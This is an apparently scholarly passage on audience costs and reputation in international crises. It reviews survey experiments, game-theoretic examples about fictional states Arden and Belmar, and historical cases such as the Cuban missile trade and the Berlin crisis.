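Renshon, Dafoe and Huth used two survey experiments in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* to test whether people attach a reputation to the leader or to the country. The first, in 2014, had 1,804 Americans read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. The description randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in its last two disputes with B, whether it still had the same leader, and whether that leader had complete control over foreign policy or very little.

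On average, respondents put the chance that A would stand firm at 35% if it had backed down before and 80% if it had stood firm before. When the leader had complete control, past conduct changed the estimate by 51 points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 points if a new leader had taken over, so more than half of the effect remained after a change of leader. When the leader had very little control, keeping the same leader added only 16 points to the effect.

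Participants in a second experiment considered a detailed scenario of a confrontation between the United States and Iran. Past firmness raised their estimate of the chance that Iran would stand firm from 32% to 66%. Keeping the same leader increased the effect of past conduct by 11 percentage points if the leader was influential and by 5 if not.

These differences suggest that Guisinger and Smith's voters would recover only part of their country's credibility by dismissing the prime minister, though the experiments measured beliefs about resolve, not honesty. They would recover more if she had made the decision alone than if her cabinet and parliament had shared it. The experiments also told people exactly what the country had done. A real government has to notice past conduct among everything else it knows, so reputation could matter much less in a real dispute.

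Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no statistically significant difference between states that still had the leader who yielded and states that had replaced that leader. A modest difference would be hard to detect in their data, so this result needn't contradict the experiments. Lupton (2018), in *Reexamining Reputation for Resolve*, found that individual leaders played a larger role. Leaders who responded more forcefully to a challenge went longer before the same foreign leader challenged them again. The pattern for states was similar but less consistent, and the results depended on how researchers measure resolve.

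In a separate survey experiment, Lupton found that a new leader's firm statements influenced people more in early encounters than in later ones, and that first impressions affected later judgments. Statements also created expectations, and a leader's reputation rose or fell depending on whether she met them. The experiment comes closer to testing audience costs abroad than the dispute data do, because it covers leaders' statements as well as their actions. In her book, *Reputation for Resolve*, Lupton adds archival research on American–Soviet relations and concludes that leaders who act less firmly than they led others to expect suffer severe consequences.

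However, *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, a chapter on another of Lupton's experiments, reports that the state's existing reputation and its interest in the issue both consistently affected how people judged a new leader. If Arden's new prime minister inherits a record of broken threats, she may be able to repair the state's reputation, but her first few statements will matter more than usual.

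### Standing firm after a retreat

A recent retreat could also make a state more likely to fight next time. After the fall of South Vietnam in 1975, President Ford responded forcefully when Cambodia seized the American container ship *Mayaguez*, to show that the United States still had resolve. Clare and Danilovic (2010), in *Multiple audiences and reputation building in international conflicts*, argue that a state has reason to rebuild its reputation if it has failed in past disputes and faces several strategic rivals. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo report that, in Clare and Danilovic's data on long-standing rivals, states that had backed down were more likely to start a later dispute.

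If Corran expects this, Arden's loss of the first island may not encourage Corran to take the second. In the earlier example, conceding the first island lowered the chance that Arden would fight for the second from 60% to 43%. Suppose Arden's prime minister now values fighting 12 more than before because it would restore her reputation. She will then fight if *k* is below 92 instead of 80, which brings the chance back to 60%.

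Governments may expect a state that has just backed down to be especially firm in the next crisis, but this expectation can't fully cancel the harm to its reputation. If every government assumed the state would be as firm as any other, backing down wouldn't damage its reputation, and the state would have no reason to be especially firm afterwards.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted only disputes that another state started, so that a state picking a fight to restore its image wouldn't be counted as one challenged for looking weak. States that had yielded still faced more challenges. Any extra firmness their opponents expected after a retreat apparently wasn't enough to deter them, which is dangerous if the leader who has just retreated is determined not to do so again.

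## Public demands, secret talks and leaks

A state can keep a retreat out of the public record only if few people know what it originally demanded. Arden's prime minister therefore has to decide how much of her position to make public before she negotiates with Belmar. A public demand can win her a better settlement, but it also rules out settlements she would otherwise have accepted.

### How a public demand narrows the choices

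Suppose Arden and Belmar are dividing fishing rights worth 100, and each gets 30 if the talks fail. Any split that gives Arden between 30 and 70 is better for both than failure. Arden's prime minister then announces that she will win at least 60, and she would lose support worth 25 if she accepted less. A share of 50 is now worth only 25 to her, so she would rather let the talks fail. The least she will accept has risen from 30 to 55, which is worth 30 to her after the lost support.

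Belmar would still rather give her 60 and keep 40 than let the talks fail. *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (Leventoğlu and Tarar, 2005) uses this kind of leverage to explain why negotiators often promise their constituents specific gains before talks begin.

But Belmar's president can do the same. If he also demands 60 and would lose 25 by accepting less, he needs 55 too. Together they need 110, so no deal is possible and each gets 30. Without the speeches, an even split would have given each 50. Neither government has misjudged the other. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2009), in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, likewise find that public commitments can provide leverage even when both sides know everything relevant, so there is no resolve left to signal.

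With a penalty of 20, each leader needs at least 50, so an even split is the only deal they can agree on. After the penalty, that split is worth 30 to each of them, no better than failure. The table shows what each leader ends up with, assuming that they split the rights evenly if both stay silent, and that if only one demands 60, that leader gets it.

| Penalty for accepting less than 60 | Neither demands 60 | Only Arden does | Both do |
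|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 each | Arden 60, Belmar 40 | 42 each, after an even split |
| 20 | 50 each | Arden 60, Belmar 40 | 30 each, after an even split |
| 25 | 50 each | Arden 60, Belmar 40 | 30 each, with no deal |

When the penalty is 8, each leader does better by making a public demand, getting 60 instead of 50 if the other stays silent and 42 instead of 40 if the other makes one too. Both therefore make demands and get 42 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had stayed silent. Leventoğlu and Tarar find that this prisoner's dilemma arises when the two negotiators face fairly similar penalties for breaking a public commitment. Secret negotiations can avoid it because they prevent both leaders from making public demands.

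With the larger penalties, a leader whose rival has already demanded 60 does better to keep quiet and take 40. This gives the advantage to whoever speaks first, and the danger is that both leaders will make demands before either has heard the other's.

All these figures assume that voters don't punish a leader when talks collapse. If the prime minister also lost 25 for returning without a deal, she would again accept anything above 30, and her demand would give her no leverage. If she lost only 10, her minimum would be 45. Her actual loss would probably be between zero and 25, since she can say she refused a bad deal but can hardly call the outcome a success. Voters may not punish every compromise either. *The Power of Compromise* (2020) challenges the common assumption that leaders who compromise lose approval, and tests how they can avoid losing it. If the prime minister can present an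 even split as a good result, her public demand commits her less than it appears to.

### Why leaders go private

Baum found that American presidents tend to avoid publicity when only modest interests are at stake. *Going Private* identifies an exception for presidents who are quite confident of winning if fighting breaks out, because they have less reason to fear the political damage of a bad outcome.

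Baum also argues that an appeal to the public can make a threat less credible. If Arden's prime minister calls for a show of national determination and gets a few hundred people in the rain, Belmar learns something she would rather have hidden. Wu (2017), in *Bargaining in Public*, describes a case that resembles this. In 2008 Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, defied Beijing by asking voters whether Taiwan should seek United Nations membership under that name. He held the referendum on the day of the presidential election to attract attention. Turnout was 76% for the election but only 35% for the referendum, which needed 50% to be valid, and Chen backed down. (The opposition had urged a boycott, so the low turnout partly reflected party politics.)

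Wu treats publicity as something a leader can raise or lower through repeated statements, party support and control over what officials say. In Wu's model, moderately accountable leaders raise the publicity of a threat to signal how willing their public is to fight, and highly accountable leaders lower it for the same purpose. That could help explain why elected leaders often avoid public threats, even though they should gain the most from them in Fearon's theory. Wu also finds that if leaders tend to seek publicity in every crisis, citizens who don't want a war may pretend to support one, and leaders might then mistake that support for resolve.

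### Letting the target give in quietly

Fearon's theory focuses on the sender's audience. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) gives the target an audience too. A public threat is then harder for the sender to drop, but also harder for the target to obey, because the target's own audience will see it give in.

The earlier one-shot game can show the effect with two changes. Arden's cost of war, *k*, is now equally likely to be anything from 20 to 60. Belmar's president also now loses 30 from humiliation if he concedes to a public threat, but nothing if he concedes to a private one. As before, he gets 100 if Arden backs down and −40 from war, and Arden has an even chance of winning a war over an island worth 100.

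| Arden's threat | Chance Arden would fight | Chance at which Belmar concedes | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, no audience cost | 75% | 71.4% | Belmar concedes |
| Public, audience cost of 5 | 87.5% | 92.9% | Belmar usually resists, and the chance of war is 83% |
| Public, audience cost of 10 | 100% | 92.9% | Belmar concedes and its president loses 30 |

Kurizaki's main result is that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one. In this example, the private threat is the least credible of the three, yet it works as well as the public threat that Arden is certain to carry out. The public threat in the middle row is more credible than the private one but usually ends in war, because going public raises the credibility Belmar requires by more than it raises Arden's willingness to fight. If public humiliation lowered the president's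 payoff by 50 instead of 30, he would fight rather than give in to any public threat, even one he was certain Arden would carry out.

Secrecy doesn't make Arden's threat more credible, though. In the original version of the game, where *k* could be as high as 120, only 30% of prime ministers would fight without an audience cost, and Belmar would ignore a private threat. A private threat suits a sender whose target already has good reason to think the sender will fight. Some evidence suggests that governments do listen to private messages. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) finds, in documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–1963, that private Soviet statements influenced White House assessments of Soviet resolve more than public ones did.

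Kurizaki's example is the dispute between the United States and Britain over the Alaska-Canada border. President Theodore Roosevelt let British leaders know privately that he was prepared to use troops if an arbitration panel didn't support the American claim. In 1903 the British judge on the panel sided with the Americans on the main questions. Many Canadians were furious, but Britain had accepted a legal ruling and hadn't visibly surrendered to a threat.

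### The missiles in Turkey

The Cuban missile crisis ended with a secret American concession. On 27 October 1962, five days after President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba, Moscow radio broadcast a letter in which Khrushchev offered to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba if the United States removed its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The Jupiters were close to obsolete, and Kennedy told his advisers that most people would think it a fair trade. But Turkey belonged to NATO, and removing the missiles in response to a public Soviet demand would have suggested that the United States would trade its allies' security for its own.

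That evening Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kennedy repeated the offer of a public promise not to invade Cuba. He also said that the Jupiters would be gone within four or five months, but that this part of the arrangement had to stay secret. Only a few of the president's advisers knew about it. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles, and the last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

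Khrushchev had made his demand in public, so secrecy hid only Kennedy's concession. Kennedy could give Khrushchev much of what he asked for while appearing to Americans and their allies to refuse it. Khrushchev had to turn his ships round and remove his missiles from Cuba publicly, without mentioning what he had received in return. That probably weakened him against the colleagues who removed him in 1964.

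Soviet records suggest that Khrushchev had probably decided to withdraw before he heard about the secret offer, so it isn't certain how much the offer contributed to the outcome. But it shows what Kennedy was willing to concede as long as the concession stayed secret.

The administration then put false accounts on the public record to protect the secret. Secretary of State Dean Rusk assured senators in early 1963 that there had been no trade. An article in the *Saturday Evening Post* quoted an unnamed official who said that Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had "wanted a Munich" for suggesting that the bases in Turkey be given up. Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir to hide how explicit the deal had been, and admitted it only in 1989. For a generation, anyone who studied the crisis for lessons about threats saw a record in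 which the Soviet Union backed down because of American firmness alone.

### Who leaks, and what the public learns

Somebody may publish a private position whether or not the leader wants it published. The consequences depend on who does it and why.

| Who discloses | What they can gain | What enters the public record |
|---|---|---|
| The leader, through unnamed officials | Pressure on the target, with some room to retreat | A threat that nobody has officially made |
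| A rival or official at home | Votes, or control over policy | A concession the leader was hiding, or a threat she hoped to drop quietly |
| The adversary | Revenge, or a weaker opponent | The leader's private words, perhaps selected or edited |

Suppose an aide to Arden's prime minister tells a newspaper that she has privately warned Belmar the navy will fight. Retreating after an open threat would carry an audience cost of 50. If she retreats after the leak, she can say the story was wrong, and perhaps 60% of the people who would have punished her will believe her, which lowers the audience cost to about 20. In the original game, 50% of possible prime ministers would fight at that cost, compared with 80% after a broadcast and 30% after a purely private message. Because a deliberate leak commits her a little, Belmar should treat it as weak evidence that she will fight.

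Some leaks may commit a government more than this. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) describes American officials telling the *Washington Post* and other outlets about tactics they were developing to target Russia's senior leaders, in the hope of deterring interference in the 2020 election. It calls such open declarations tying-hands signals, because the Trump administration couldn't easily back away from them. This is questionable because the officials described something the United States might do. If it did nothing, voters would have had trouble noticing, since most of these operations are secret.

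Leaks by domestic rivals usually reveal a concession. Suppose the prime minister has told Belmar privately that she would accept 45% of the fishing rights, and an official who thinks this is too little tells the opposition. She now has to defend the offer or disown it. If she disowns it by promising never to accept less than 60%, she makes the same public demand as before, with the same risk of deadlock, but at a time her opponents chose. Belmar, meanwhile, has read that she would take 45% and sees little reason to offer more. An admiral who wants a war can instead leak a private threat, so that the prime minister can no longer drop it unnoticed.

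In a talk summarised by Tufts University, Troitskiy warned that relying too heavily on secrecy invites strategic leaks, true or false, which can upset negotiations and support stories of incompetence or bias. A false leak is awkward for a leader because the best way to refute it is to publish what she really offered. He applied his warning to American diplomacy with Russia and Ukraine since late 2024, which had swung between private channels and bursts of public optimism. Secrecy can make an agreement easier to reach, but Troitskiy also pointed out that voters who learn about a deal only at the end may feel blindsided and refuse to ratify it.

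An adversary may have reasons both to publish a private threat and to keep it secret. If Belmar's president intends to give in, publishing Arden's threat would humiliate him and make it harder for Arden to back down. But he may want his voters to hear it if he intends to resist. He is more likely to gain by publishing a secret concession from Arden, because that would mostly damage Arden's prime minister.

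Hostile governments can also expose remarks made privately to other people. Myrick cites the release of transcripts of Hillary Clinton's speeches, which led the *New York Times* to report in a 2016 headline that she liked covert action if it stayed covert. American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia had stolen the emails containing the transcripts. Politicians usually avoid discussing covert action in public, which Myrick connects to a long-standing perception that Americans find it distasteful. Clinton had not made a threat or broken a promise, but she now had to answer to voters for what she had told private audiences.

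### Denials and cover stories

A leak does less damage if the government refuses to treat it as a statement of policy. In September 1970 the Nixon administration discovered that the Soviet Union was building a submarine base at Cienfuegos in Cuba. News of the base reached the press, possibly because a spokesman mentioned it by mistake. As Wu recounts, officials were then told not to confirm it or raise it in outside meetings, while Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, played down its seriousness. The two governments settled the matter without a public confrontation. Americans had learned about the base, but Nixon had not told them what he would do about it, so he could reach an agreement without breaking a public promise.

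A secret concession is harder to deny convincingly when nothing public explains the result. If Belmar suddenly withdraws its crews after weeks of defiance, Arden's voters may wonder what their prime minister gave away. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2025) models a government that can pursue a goal through a public action, which its audience sees, and a secret one, which the audience discovers only some of the time. The audience objects more to the secret action and wants to prevent it, but only the government knows how well each action works. The public action can therefore serve as a cover story, because it gives the audience another explanation for success.

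Suppose voters think there is a 30% chance that the prime minister has made a secret deal, and that a deal would certainly make Belmar withdraw. If Belmar had a 10% chance of withdrawing without a deal, voters who saw it withdraw would put the chance of a deal at 81%. If a visible naval blockade raised Belmar's chance of withdrawing without a deal to 50%, they would put it at 46%. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba similarly gave Americans less reason to ask whether he had made a deal over the missiles in Turkey.

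Cover stories also distort what other states learn. Corran may conclude that Arden's blockade worked, when in fact Arden paid for the withdrawal. If Corran is then more inclined to give way to Arden's next blockade, Arden gains from a reputation it didn't earn. But if nobody tells Arden's next government about the deal, that government may expect too much from blockades.

### Why an enemy might believe a secret promise

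The Jupiter deal required Khrushchev to trust a promise that the Americans refused to make in public. *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) explains how such a promise can be credible. A leader with strong opposition at home takes a risk by making it, because her adversary can reveal it and her domestic opponents can then punish her.

Suppose Arden's prime minister secretly promises not to build a naval base on the island if Belmar withdraws its crews. The deal is worth 15 to her, and she would gain another 20 by breaking the promise later and building the base. If the promise became public, she would lose 40 at home. If she breaks the promise, Belmar will publish it. If she keeps it, there is still a 10% chance that it becomes public some other way.

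Keeping the promise is worth 15 − 4 = 11 to the prime minister on average, and breaking it is worth 35 − 40 = −5. If she intended to break it, she would do better not to make it, so Belmar can believe her. The 10% risk corresponds to what Yarhi-Milo calls "autonomous risk", the danger of exposure that leaders can't fully control but accept when they enter secret talks. A leader who expected little from the deal wouldn't take that risk.

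Contrary to the usual view, the argument implies that domestic weakness can make a leader's promise more credible. If the prime minister's loss from exposure were less than about 22, she would do better to break the promise, so a popular leader with a feeble opposition couldn't reassure Belmar in this way. The loss fits the definition of an audience cost, since she suffers it for making a commitment and abandoning it. But her voters are angry that she made the promise, not that she broke it, and they find out about it only because she broke it.

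Yarhi-Milo examines two cases. In 1972 Nixon gave Chinese leaders private assurances, including some about Taiwan, that conservatives in his own party would have attacked. In 1993 Israeli officials negotiated secretly with the Palestine Liberation Organization, which their government had long refused to deal with, before the two sides signed the first Oslo Accord. In both cases exposure could have done serious damage at home. It is plausible that this risk made the assurances believable, but the leaders on the other side may also have believed them because they could see why Nixon and the Israeli government wanted an agreement.

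Successful denials weaken this mechanism. If the prime minister could persuade 60% of her potential critics that Belmar had invented the promise, her loss from exposure would be only 16. She would then do better by breaking the promise (19) than by keeping it (13.4), so Belmar should no longer believe her. To be credible, a secret assurance therefore needs some evidence of it that the other side could produce.

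The missile trade shows how much a written record can matter. On 29 October 1962 Dobrynin brought Attorney General Robert Kennedy a letter from Khrushchev that put the arrangement in writing. Kennedy returned it the next day, explaining that such a document could badly damage his political career later. His refusal kept the Soviet Union from getting the evidence that would have made the American promise safest to rely on. The Soviet Union could still have announced the deal, but Kennedy could have contradicted Dobrynin's account. Khrushchev accepted this, perhaps because he had few alternatives by then, or because he could see that the Jupiters were worth little to the Americans.

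The adversary must also be willing to reveal the promise. If Belmar's president hid the talks from his own hardliners, revealing the promise would harm him too, which makes his threat to expose her less believable. Once she has broken the promise, though, he may have little left to protect.

*Costly Concealment* (2022) argues that even a friendly public manner can be informative, although theorists have usually dismissed it as cheap talk because a hostile government can be polite too. The paper's reason is that keeping up a cooperative front while secretly planning something else makes the plan harder to prepare. For example, a prime minister secretly planning to seize the island might have to keep her own coastguard and most of her cabinet out of the planning. If leaks are common, more of these plans come to light, so a long period without any sign of one should be more reassuring.

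### Secrets that enemies keep together

Adversaries sometimes hide each other's actions without having promised to. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew combat missions against American aircraft. Lawfare recounts that the American government detected them but kept the secret, even though exposing the Soviet role would have embarrassed Moscow. The secret became public only about half a century later, when the United States declassified a wave of intelligence documents.

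The political scientist Austin Carson explains this secrecy as a way of controlling escalation. *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) sets out the theory for Korea, and Carson's later book, *Secret Wars*, applies it more widely. If Washington had announced that Soviet airmen were killing Americans, the public might have demanded a wider war. The Soviet Union would have found it harder to limit its role or withdraw while its allies watched. Much like the two televised fishing demands, an announcement would have made it harder for each side to accept an outcome that both could tolerate.

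Shulsky (2019), in *Secret Wars*, a review of Carson's book, separates this protection from a second effect. A government that intervenes covertly, or says nothing when its enemy does, can signal that it wants to keep the war limited. Each side can see whether the other stays silent, so the two can bargain over the war's limits without discussing them. This signal is the opposite of an audience cost, since each leader shows restraint by passing up a chance to make backing down harder.

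This cooperation doesn't require trust. Suppose exposing Belmar's covert pilots would bring Arden a propaganda gain worth 5 but raise the chance of a wider war by 10 percentage points, and that Arden would lose 200 in such a war. Arden's expected loss from exposure is 20 and its gain is only 5, so it keeps quiet out of self-interest. It would publish if the propaganda became valuable enough, or if it decided that a wider war was coming anyway.

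ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* discusses interventions that were common knowledge but that the governments involved, even enemies, still refused to acknowledge. An official announcement can change the situation even when it tells people nothing new, because a leader who has acknowledged an attack then has to explain what she is doing about it. A formal model by Afiq bin Oslan and Johnson examines the same behaviour in espionage, where two governments that feign ignorance can maintain an appearance of normality and protect their trade and other cooperation.

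The United States may have had other reasons for its silence in Korea. It may have wanted to hide how well it could listen to Soviet radio traffic, or it may have doubted that it could win a wider war and wanted to avoid a public argument about starting one. The second explanation is close to Carson's, but the first would have kept Washington quiet even if it had not feared escalation.

Carson's argument is also uncomfortable for democracies, because it implies that governments keep an intervention limited by hiding it from the same voters whose anger makes a public threat believable. American voters had no chance to judge whether their government was right to conceal a fight with another nuclear power, because most of them learned of it decades after the officials responsible had left office.

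## Whether adversaries believe public threats

A public threat can narrow the prime minister's choices without Belmar realising it. Belmar's government first has to notice her broadcast among everything else Arden's politicians say, and take it as a promise about the island. It then has to guess how Arden's voters would react to a retreat and how much their reaction would worry her. Finally, its estimate of the chance that she will fight has to rise enough to change its plans.

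In the one-shot game, an audience cost of 50 made Belmar give way every time because Belmar knew about it. Suppose instead that Belmar can't tell whether the cost is 50 or zero. If it is 50, 80% of possible prime ministers would fight; if it is zero, 30% would. Belmar gives way every time only if it is at least 83% sure that the cost is 50. If it is only 75% sure, it resists two threats in three. If Arden's audience cost really is 50, Arden then ends up at war 53% of the time, whereas it would have avoided war entirely if Belmar had been certain of the cost.

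### Americans judging a foreign leader

Most surveys on audience costs ask people about their own leader. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) asked people in the target country about the leader making the threat. In October 2025, 1,404 Americans read about an imaginary dispute over an American military base in Country B, a neighbour and rival of Country A. Some were told that Country A's leader threatened to remove the base by force unless the United States withdrew, and the others that the leader made no threat. In both versions the United States said it would keep the base and Country A did nothing. The outcome was therefore the same with and without the threat, as the strict definition of an audience cost requires.

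The researchers also randomly described Country A as a democracy or a dictatorship. They varied its military strength, its motives and what it had at stake, and placed the dispute in either Europe or the Middle East. Without a stated region, respondents might have pictured a European democracy and a Middle Eastern dictatorship, and reacted to the region instead of the political system.

The experiment had two stages, because it would be awkward to ask people whether a threat was believable after telling them it hadn't been carried out. Respondents first said how likely Country A was to attack if the Americans stayed. They then learned that it hadn't attacked, and said whether they thought its people approved of how their leader had handled the situation.

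| | Democracy | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a threat on the share who thought an attack likely | +21.8 points | +23.7 points |
| Effect of an empty threat on the share who expected the leader's own people to approve | −27.1 points | −30.0 points |

Across both kinds of government, an empty threat lowered expected approval by 28.6 points. Ordinary Americans evidently readily imagined that foreigners would object to an empty threat. But the survey asked them directly what Country A's people would think, and an official reading a foreign leader's speech might never consider that question.

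The 28.6 points also aren't an estimate of how many foreigners would object, because the respondents were guessing how a whole public would react, as were the British members of Parliament whom Tomz interviewed.

Takei and colleagues didn't separate inconsistency costs from belligerence costs, because they thought the distinction didn't affect whether the target recognises an audience cost. But it does affect whether the target should believe the threat, since only an inconsistency cost gives a leader a reason to carry it out.

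### No visible advantage for democracies

Neither difference between democracies and dictatorships was statistically significant (*p* = 0.579 for expected approval and 0.716 for the chance of an attack). Both estimates slightly favoured the dictatorship, contrary to the idea that foreigners find democratic threats more believable. However, the reported *p*-values imply a margin of error of about 10 points on each difference, so the results are still compatible with a democratic advantage of 7 or 8 points.

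The approval question also leaves out the power to remove a leader, which is where Fearon expected democracies to differ. People can think a dictator's subjects are just as angry as voters in a democracy while doubting that they can remove him. The question about an attack is a better test, since anyone who thought the dictator was safe from punishment should have found the threat less believable, but respondents apparently didn't reason that way. However, the scenario left open whether the dictator answered to a party or a junta, a distinction Weeks found important.

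Respondents may also have believed the threats for reasons unrelated to audience costs. A threat shows that Country A cares about the base, and failing to carry it out could damage Country A's reputation abroad. Takei and colleagues acknowledge that reputation abroad could explain why public threats work. To isolate the effect of the home audience, a study would at least have to compare a public threat with the same threat made privately.

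Belief also has to rise far enough to affect what the target does. In the original one-shot game, Belmar needed to think the chance of a fight was above 71.4% before it would concede. If a broadcast raised Belmar's estimate from 30% to 52%, it would have had about as large an effect as the threats in the survey, and Belmar would still send its crews. (The survey figures are changes in the share of people who thought an attack likely, so they don't translate directly into one government's estimate.)

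### Public and private threats side by side

Takei had already compared public and private threats in *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2024), using a conjoint experiment. Respondents in such an experiment judge descriptions made up of several features, each set at random. One description might combine a strong navy, an unpopular leader and a televised threat, and another a weak navy, a popular leader and a private message. The researcher estimates the effect of publicity by comparing the average answer for descriptions containing a public threat with the average for those containing a private one. Because the other features are random, they balance out over many descriptions.

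Takei's 1,203 American respondents thought a country was more likely to stand firm if it had made a threat, whether public or private. Public threats had a slightly larger effect, but the main result is that private threats, which voters couldn't hear, had most of the same effect. Takei also found that the effect of a public threat depended on conditions inside the country making it, and concluded that domestic audience costs made public threats credible. This inference is reasonable, because a country's internal politics should matter less if public threats work only by putting its reputation abroad at stake.

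Another conjoint experiment, published in *Security Studies* in 2024, found minimal evidence that a threat's credibility depended on whether it was made publicly or privately. Precise threats were more credible than vague ones, as one would expect if people need to be able to recognise a retreat. But threats were less credible when the leader justified them by appealing to reputation. This fits the theory poorly, because a leader who says that her country's reputation depends on keeping her word is saying what she would lose by breaking it. Respondents may have thought that a leader who appeals to reputation has no better reason to fight.

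Every respondent in a conjoint experiment sees whether a threat was made publicly or privately. The experiment can therefore show whether people consider publicity important once they know about it, but not whether governments notice public threats or whether officials take a speech as seriously as a message addressed to them.

### Soviet threats over Berlin

*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, the document study of the 1958–1963 Berlin crisis, addresses both problems. Katagiri and Min collected 3,977 American diplomatic documents reporting private Soviet statements, 10,715 translations of public ones, and 3,726 White House documents. They split these into passages of about 300 words and classified a sample of nearly 2,000 by hand, according to whether each passage expressed a Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin or reported a perception of it. They then trained a statistical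 model on this sample to classify the rest. They also listed 91 hostile actions reported in the *New York Times*, 81 of which involved detaining or halting military convoys and transports.

They then tested whether White House officials wrote more documents about Soviet resolve in weeks with more threats or hostile actions. The average was about 2.5 documents a week. The table gives the estimated long-run effect of one more statement or action, counting only statements by senior Soviet figures. The ranges cover estimates with and without controls for elections, other disputes and the change of president.

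| One additional | Extra White House documents | Increase over the weekly average |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | 0.29 to 0.37 | 12% to 15% |
| Private threat | 0.13 to 0.21 | 5% to 8% |
| Public threat | 0.04 to 0.07 | 2% to 3% |

If public threats are more credible because they tie leaders' hands, they should have had more influence than private ones. Instead, the estimated effect of private threats is larger, and that of public threats is too small to distinguish from zero. However, the evidence that private threats mattered more is weaker than these estimates suggest. For statements by senior officials, the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its margin of error, assuming the two estimates' errors are unrelated. The difference is clearer when the analysis includes statements from all sources, though adding controls weakens it there too.

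Katagiri and Min attribute the pattern to noise. American officials received an enormous number of public statements and had much else to think about. Only 13 of 172 National Security Council meetings from 1958 until Kennedy's death explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin. Soviet leaders also used public statements to address their own citizens, allies and neutral countries, so these statements varied more in how threatening they were than private messages did. In October 1961 Kennedy welcomed a confidential correspondence with Khrushchev partly because their letters could be "free from the polemics" of the public debate.

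Voters who can punish a leader for backing down also give her a reason to look tough, so a foreign government may see a show of resolve as only an attempt to impress them. During the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Nixon administration put American forces on high alert (DEFCON 3) to show resolve to Moscow. Many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal, and others underestimated how serious the alert was.

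This ambiguity would be a problem even if foreign governments reasoned perfectly. In the one-shot game with an audience cost of 30, suppose Arden's prime minister gains popularity worth 15 by making a threat. She gets this whether she later fights or retreats, so it makes bluffing more attractive without making her more willing to fight. To discourage bluffers, Belmar has to resist 88% of threats instead of 77%, and the chance of war rises from 46% to 53%.

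### What the Berlin documents can't settle

The number of White House documents about Soviet resolve is an imperfect measure of whether officials believed Soviet threats. Officials could write a great deal about a threat they doubted or very little about one they took for granted. Private messages from Soviet officials also tend to generate paperwork because somebody has to report them and draft replies, so the count may overstate the messages' influence.

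The averages also cover all kinds of threatening statements, while audience cost theory is mainly about rare, explicit commitments. In November 1958 Khrushchev publicly gave the Western powers six months to leave Berlin. We can learn little about the effect of an ultimatum like that from the effect of one more hostile radio commentary. Katagiri and Min accept that an unmistakable public threat may carry more weight than a private one, but argue that such threats are rare. They couldn't run the same analysis on the most dangerous months of 1961 because that period lasted only 22 or 23 weeks.

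Finally, all these threats came from the Soviet Union and its East German ally. Khrushchev's colleagues could remove him, as they did in 1964, but he didn't face voters who had watched him make a promise. The study shows how one democracy read threats from a closed political system. We would need records from Moscow to learn whether Soviet officials gave more weight to American speeches, and historians doubt that Khrushchev paid much attention to Kennedy's domestic audience.

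### Costs that receivers overlook

Receivers can also fail to infer resolve from a sunk cost. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, found experimentally that senders with high resolve were more likely to take on extra costs, as the theory predicts, but that doing so didn't change how credible receivers thought their threats were.

One explanation is that the reasoning is difficult. To learn from Arden's naval exercise, Belmar has to ask whether an irresolute Arden would have paid for it. An audience cost may be easier to understand because most people know how embarrassing it is to break a promise. This could explain why Takei and colleagues' respondents recognised the audience cost, while Quek's receivers made no use of the cost in their experiment, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

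Tying hands and sinking costs both seem to affect how politicians judge resolve. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found this in a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and found the same among the public (*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*). But the legislators differed in how much they believed the signals, and these differences were associated with their general views on foreign policy rather than their experience. Arden's broadcast may therefore convince one Belmar president but not the next, even if both know the same facts about Arden's voters.

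Observers' feelings about a particular country may also affect whether they believe its threats. Some foreign observers took Chinese military exercises around Taiwan as evidence that China was willing to fight, while others took them as evidence that China would stop short of real military action. Earlier experiments suggested that people judge resolve by a state's capabilities, stakes, past behaviour and costly signals. Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, argue that there is good reason to expect subjective feelings to matter too. Surveys about an unnamed "Country A" leave out most of those feelings.

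People may also find hostile signals easier to believe than friendly ones. In the experiment in *Quick on the Draw*, Americans saw mobilising a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression, but didn't see removing even a large part as conciliatory. This helps a leader who only needs to look dangerous. It helps less if she must also persuade the target that she will leave it alone once it complies, because a target that expects an attack either way has little reason to give in.

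### Announcing what a signal will mean

If targets struggle to interpret signals, a state could explain in advance what its signals will mean. Sawada and colleagues model a version of this idea in which a state commits itself to a signalling rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute, but remains free to fight or back down. They assume that the challenger understands the costs involved, and they offer no evidence about how governments receive threats.

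Arden might pass a law requiring a naval exercise whenever the government would be willing to fight for the island. An exercise normally has to be expensive enough to deter an irresolute government from holding one. Because the law prevents such a government from holding one, the exercise can be cheap as long as Belmar can see it. The law could also require exercises only when the government would not be willing to fight, so that the absence of an exercise signals resolve. This saves money if Arden will probably be willing to fight, because exercises are then rarer. Sawada and colleagues find that such a rule is better for a defender than audience costs too small to prevent bluffing, and leads to less war.

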